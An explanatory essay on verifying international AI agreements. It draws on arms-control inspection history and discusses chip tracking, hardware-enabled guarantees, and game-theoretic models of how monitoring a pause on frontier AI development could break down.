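If the host's gain from cheating is 4, visits to declared sites are enough to deter it, and the inspecting state still prefers the agreement to an attack. If the gain is 12, only visits to any site the inspectors choose will deter the host. But those visits would make an attack worth more to the inspecting state than the agreement, so the host won't let the inspectors in. The two states then fail to agree even if the host doesn't intend to cheat.

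In Coe and Vaynman's model, this danger makes agreement impossible. If inspections revealed only whether the host was cheating, the states could always support a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, by adding inspectors until cheating was no longer worthwhile. Inspectors cost very little compared with an arms race, so mistrust alone can't explain why arms control is rare.

### Iraq, battleships and missiles

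Coe and Vaynman looked for this problem in three settings. One was Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, when the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its weapons of mass destruction but was also helping Saddam Hussein's opponents to overthrow him. The office that had hidden Iraq's weapons programmes also ran Saddam's personal security, and his palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work. Inspecting either could help someone plan a coup. The CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams, and captured recordings show Saddam and his officials discussing this danger. Almost all the inspections that Iraq obstructed involved sites like these. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons to hide.

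American investigators concluded instead that Saddam stayed ambiguous to deter Iran. Coe and Vaynman think the investigators misunderstood him. The pattern of obstructed sites supports their view, though Saddam could have had both motives. They also argue that the 2003 war wouldn't have happened if inspections had posed no danger to his regime, but Washington had other reasons to remove him.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships but not their armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could count them without inspections. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, and only inspectors could have kept track of them. Britain refused to admit inspectors, partly because they would have seen how few supplies its forces had. If France had learned of this "bareness of the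 cupboard", it might have stopped relying on Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

The third setting was the Cold War. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed that inspectors could go anywhere at any time to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they couldn't accept such inspections at their own plants either. For the 1987 INF Treaty, they designed a sensor for a Soviet missile factory. It would show whether a missile leaving the factory was a banned type, without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders had also come to suspect that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

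That suspicion is a problem for the theory as well as evidence for it. An official who dislikes an agreement for other reasons can always say that inspectors would be spies, and historians working from official papers can't easily tell when this was an excuse. Still, the same worry appears in private as well as public documents, and in countries with very different governments. Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but this figure doesn't show how much of that spending better inspections would have prevented.

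The INF case also shows that the danger depends on how negotiators design the inspections. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could inspect the host and report only whether it was complying. Both sides would have to trust the third party not to pass on anything else.

### Where AI falls on the two scales

How hard inspection is depends partly on the technology. Vaynman and Volpe, who found the "dead zone" in which arms control nearly always fails, use four features to judge how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones: what it looks like, how people develop it, how they deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it from one use to the other.

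They didn't classify AI, but it would score badly on all four. Developers train military and commercial models in much the same way and run them on the same chips, in data centres that look alike from outside. Converting a model to military use may take only some further training or new instructions. AI also scores badly on their other scale, how widely a technology has spread, because it has many uses in the armed forces and the economy.

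Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about verifying an agreement on superintelligence. They argue that a project to build it would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy, which are the best conditions for verification. This might be true of a secret government project at a remote site, but it is less convincing while companies train the most capable models as commercial products, because the last step towards superintelligence could look like work on the next product.

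The two sides of this disagreement are considering different agreements. A ban on military AI would require inspectors to find out what each model was for, whereas a limit on all training above a certain size would apply to civilian and military models alike. Coe and Vaynman draw a similar contrast for nuclear weapons. A ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium in a bomb, is fairly easy to check because production is slow and takes a few large plants. A ban on turning the material into bombs would be much harder to check because the work is quick and any military base could hide it. A limit on large training runs is more like the ban on production, though it would also stop useful civilian work.

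A technology's position on these scales can change. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze, but in 1972 they limited their missiles in the SALT I agreement. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe credit the growing difference between Soviet missiles and space rockets. In the early 1960s both used the same boosters and launch pads, so even a clear photograph couldn't show which was which. By the end of the decade the missiles were going into underground silos, while the space rockets stayed at well-known launch sites. Satellites improved in the same few years, so it's hard to say which change mattered more. AI seems to be moving in the opposite direction, as armed forces buy more of their systems from commercial developers.

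### What nuclear inspectors could measure

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors arrived at short notice, chose a missile and counted the warheads on it. The host could cover the warheads, so the inspectors learned how many there were without learning how they were built.

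Nuclear inspectors could rely on such methods because they were looking for solid objects. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe a harder case under the INF Treaty. The banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25 looked identical from outside but carried different warheads. Inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. Experts from both countries could check such a reading against an agreed standard. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, argue that nothing comparable exists for AI. Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside models, but their methods can't yet produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

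Good measurements didn't prevent New START from ending. The United States and Russia extended the treaty for five years in 2021, according to *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*, from the American defence think tank CSBA. By then the pandemic had halted inspections, and they never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026, ending its limits and inspection rights. Either government could withdraw from an AI agreement in the same way, and its rival would lose the ability to monitor the other's programme just when it most wanted to.

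### What inspectors could check for AI

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines Plan A, a proposal from the research group AI Futures Project. Under the plan, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause frontier development in 2035 when AI matched top human experts, and resume in 2040. Each country would declare its computing power. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and developers could train models only at audited sites.

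| What inspectors check | How they could check it | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Follow them from the factory and keep a register | Old stockpiles, smuggled chips |
| Data centres | Satellite pictures, power use, visits | Many small sites |
| Training runs | Records of what the chips did | Forbidden training disguised as permitted work |
| Model behaviour | Tests on a copy of the model | A different model kept elsewhere |

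Chips are the best starting point for verification because few factories can make advanced ones and a large project needs many. Large data centres are also hard to hide, but finding one is much easier than telling what its chips are doing. Under Plan A's pause, developers could do safety research but couldn't train a stronger model, though the two can involve similar experiments. To be sure which was happening, an inspector might need to see the developer's code and data, the secrets the developer most wants to keep.

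The hardest task is to show that no secret project exists. Tests of a model's behaviour, such as benchmarks, can't show this because a more capable model could exist elsewhere. Suppose a country has 10 million advanced chips and inspectors can account for 98% of them. The other 200,000 could be broken, lost or miscounted, or they could be in a secret data centre large enough to train a powerful model. As algorithms improve, a secret project would need fewer chips, so inspectors would have to account for a larger share to give the same assurance.

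Combining several weak methods can make detection likely. If chip sales records, power use data and spy reports each had an independent 40% chance of exposing a secret project, there would be a 78% chance that at least one of them would expose it. But a government planning to cheat would try to defeat all of them together, for example by putting its project inside a military base with its own power station and a guarded workforce. Coe and Vaynman argue that inspectors can sometimes prove a negative, contrary to the common view. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators could go wherever they liked in Iraq and established that the weapons were gone, but no government with a choice would grant rivals that kind of access.

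An agreement would also have to keep up with the technology. Gan notes that Baker (2023), who drew lessons for AI treaties from nuclear verification, stressed quick detection and rules that parties can update. A limit on the size of training runs, for instance, could become too loose within a year if developers learned to do more with less computing power.

### Guarantees built into the chips

Hardware built around AI chips might do some of the checking. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a proposed device that would attach a second processor to each AI chip and seal the two in a secure enclosure. The second processor could produce reliable evidence of what the AI chip had done and enforce rules on what it would do next. It would also disable the device if someone tampered with it.

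Enforcing rules goes further than verifying compliance. A government under inspection can still break its promise and accept the consequences, but a chip with built-in rules would not run the forbidden work. For the country using the chip, this is close to a foreclosure guarantee, which removes the option of breaking a promise. The state in the earlier example had a gain of 12 from undetected cheating and a penalty of 6 if caught. If the chips' rules blocked 60% of its attempts, the average gain from an undetected attempt would fall to 4.8, and the chance of detection needed to deter it would drop from 67% to 44%.

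Such devices could also make inspections less revealing. A chip might confirm that a training run stayed within the agreed limit without disclosing the model or the data, much as the INF sensor checked for banned missiles without revealing how the permitted ones worked.

Each side would have to trust the device, including any parts the other side designed. People have long suspected the US National Security Agency of planting subtle weaknesses in encryption standards, and a flaw in a physical enclosure could be even harder to find. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rivals could design the device together and justify every choice to one another. Alternatively, each could supply its own processor, and the device would lock if the two processors gave different results. Each side could also build the enclosures for the other's chips, since it would want those enclosures to be hard to open. This arrangement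 wouldn't work for the processor that enforces the rules, because whoever designed it might be able to shut down the other side's chips at will.

Inspectors would also watch the factories and take some finished devices apart. Examining one in every thousand would give them a 63% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 compromised devices. That would deter a state with a gain of 4, but it is just short of the 67% needed to deter one with a gain of 12. The chance drops to about 10% for a batch of 100. Aarne and Petrie point out that one compromised device might be enough to smuggle a powerful model out of the system, so sampling protects much better against a large secret training run than against theft. They propose other protections, such as sending devices to customers at random so that a cheat can't collect a compromised batch.

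These guarantees cover only the chips that have them. A state could keep a stockpile of ordinary chips or secretly make more, so the parties would still need to search for hidden projects. Aarne and Petrie think the parties could expand a basic version fairly quickly and reach a very high level of assurance given enough time. They acknowledge that physical security is a less established science than cryptography, and engineers can't prove that an enclosure is secure the way they can sometimes prove that software works.

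### Why a pause may become harder to police

Monitoring that works well at the start of a pause may not be enough a year or two later. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, shows why in a model with two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. Both agree to stop improving their AI for 36 months while continuing safety research, but either might secretly keep improving it.

Suppose the follower cheats as soon as the pause begins. It advances through its own research and by learning what the leader already knows. Learning from the leader provides 81% of its progress at first but shrinks to nothing as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to make up a six-month lag. If the leader can restart immediately, it has those 12 months to respond.

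The window then shrinks, although neither country breaks the agreement and the visible gap between them stays the same. Companies keep installing chips to serve their customers, and Gan assumes that total computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. If the follower waits a year before cheating, its research therefore runs twice as fast, and it catches up in 8.6 months. If it waits two years, it needs only 5.7 months.

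Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 1.0 if both race. If the leader catches the follower in time, it restarts its own programme and the race resumes. Compared with complying, the follower gains 0.7 if it cheats successfully and loses 1.5 if the leader catches it. By the formula above, the chance of detection must be at least 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or 32%, to deter cheating.

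The leader has to reach that 32% within the response window, so a shorter window requires more intensive monitoring. At the start of the pause, monitoring is sufficient if it would detect a secret programme in about 31 months on average, a rate of 0.032 detections a month. After two years, the required rate is about twice as high. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff from cooperation by 27 times the monthly rate, and the countries will accept it only while that payoff stays above the 1.0 they would get from racing.

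| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Findings per month needed | Value of cooperating, after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Cooperation stops being worthwhile for either country 18.9 months into the pause, when the window falls below 6.9 months, even though the monitors could still deter cheating after that.

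Other assumptions give very different dates:

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |

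Matched safety research helps by making the pause safer. Cooperation becomes more valuable, so each country has less to gain by cheating and is willing to spend more on monitoring. The 31.8-month figure should be read differently from the others because it marks when Gan's game stops applying, not when cooperation breaks down. By then only 4.2 months of the pause remain, and the leader would restart on schedule before a cheating follower could catch up.

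These dates are not forecasts. Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration, and took much of the rest from the AI Futures Project's scenario. He assumes that monitors never raise a false alarm, so his model leaves out the mistaken attacks and needless races that bad evidence can cause. He also gives the follower a fixed 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. If that window shrank too, cooperation could end after 12.4 months. He treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss, although in his calibration the leader would restart on schedule and still reach the most advanced stage first. Even where cooperation is possible, both countries may race if each expects the other to.

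With a 32% chance of detection, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. This is tolerable if the rival calculates as Gan assumes, but a government that feared permanent domination would want better odds. Cutting the chance of successful cheating to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring at the start of the pause. That monitoring would cost each country 5.2 at Gan's prices, while cooperation gains it only 1.5.

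The penalty for cheating can also fail to deter it. When Gan replaces his chosen risks with those in the AI Futures Project's scenario, a race started at the beginning of the pause carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. A leader that caught the follower cheating would then rather keep waiting than restart the race, so detection would not deter the follower. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research has made racing less dangerous, and cooperation holds from month 6.1 to month 10.4. The people most worried about AI may therefore find it hardest to threaten believably to resume building it.

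Gan's monitoring cost includes only resources, not the danger of revealing secrets to a rival. Coe and Vaynman assume nearly the opposite, that the expense of inspection is trivial and exposure is the real obstacle. Counting both makes agreement harder. If monitoring exposed secrets worth as much to each country as the money that country spent on it, the total cost would double, and cooperation in Gan's example would be impossible from the first day. Chips that certified compliance without revealing anything else could therefore matter more than cheaper inspectors.

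Negotiators could also slow the shrinking of the response window by limiting new chips during the pause. In Gan's model, the window shrinks only because computing power keeps growing. Inspectors can count chips leaving a factory more easily than they can tell what those chips are doing in a data centre. The limit would have to cover chips for ordinary commercial use, so companies and their customers would bear much of the cost.
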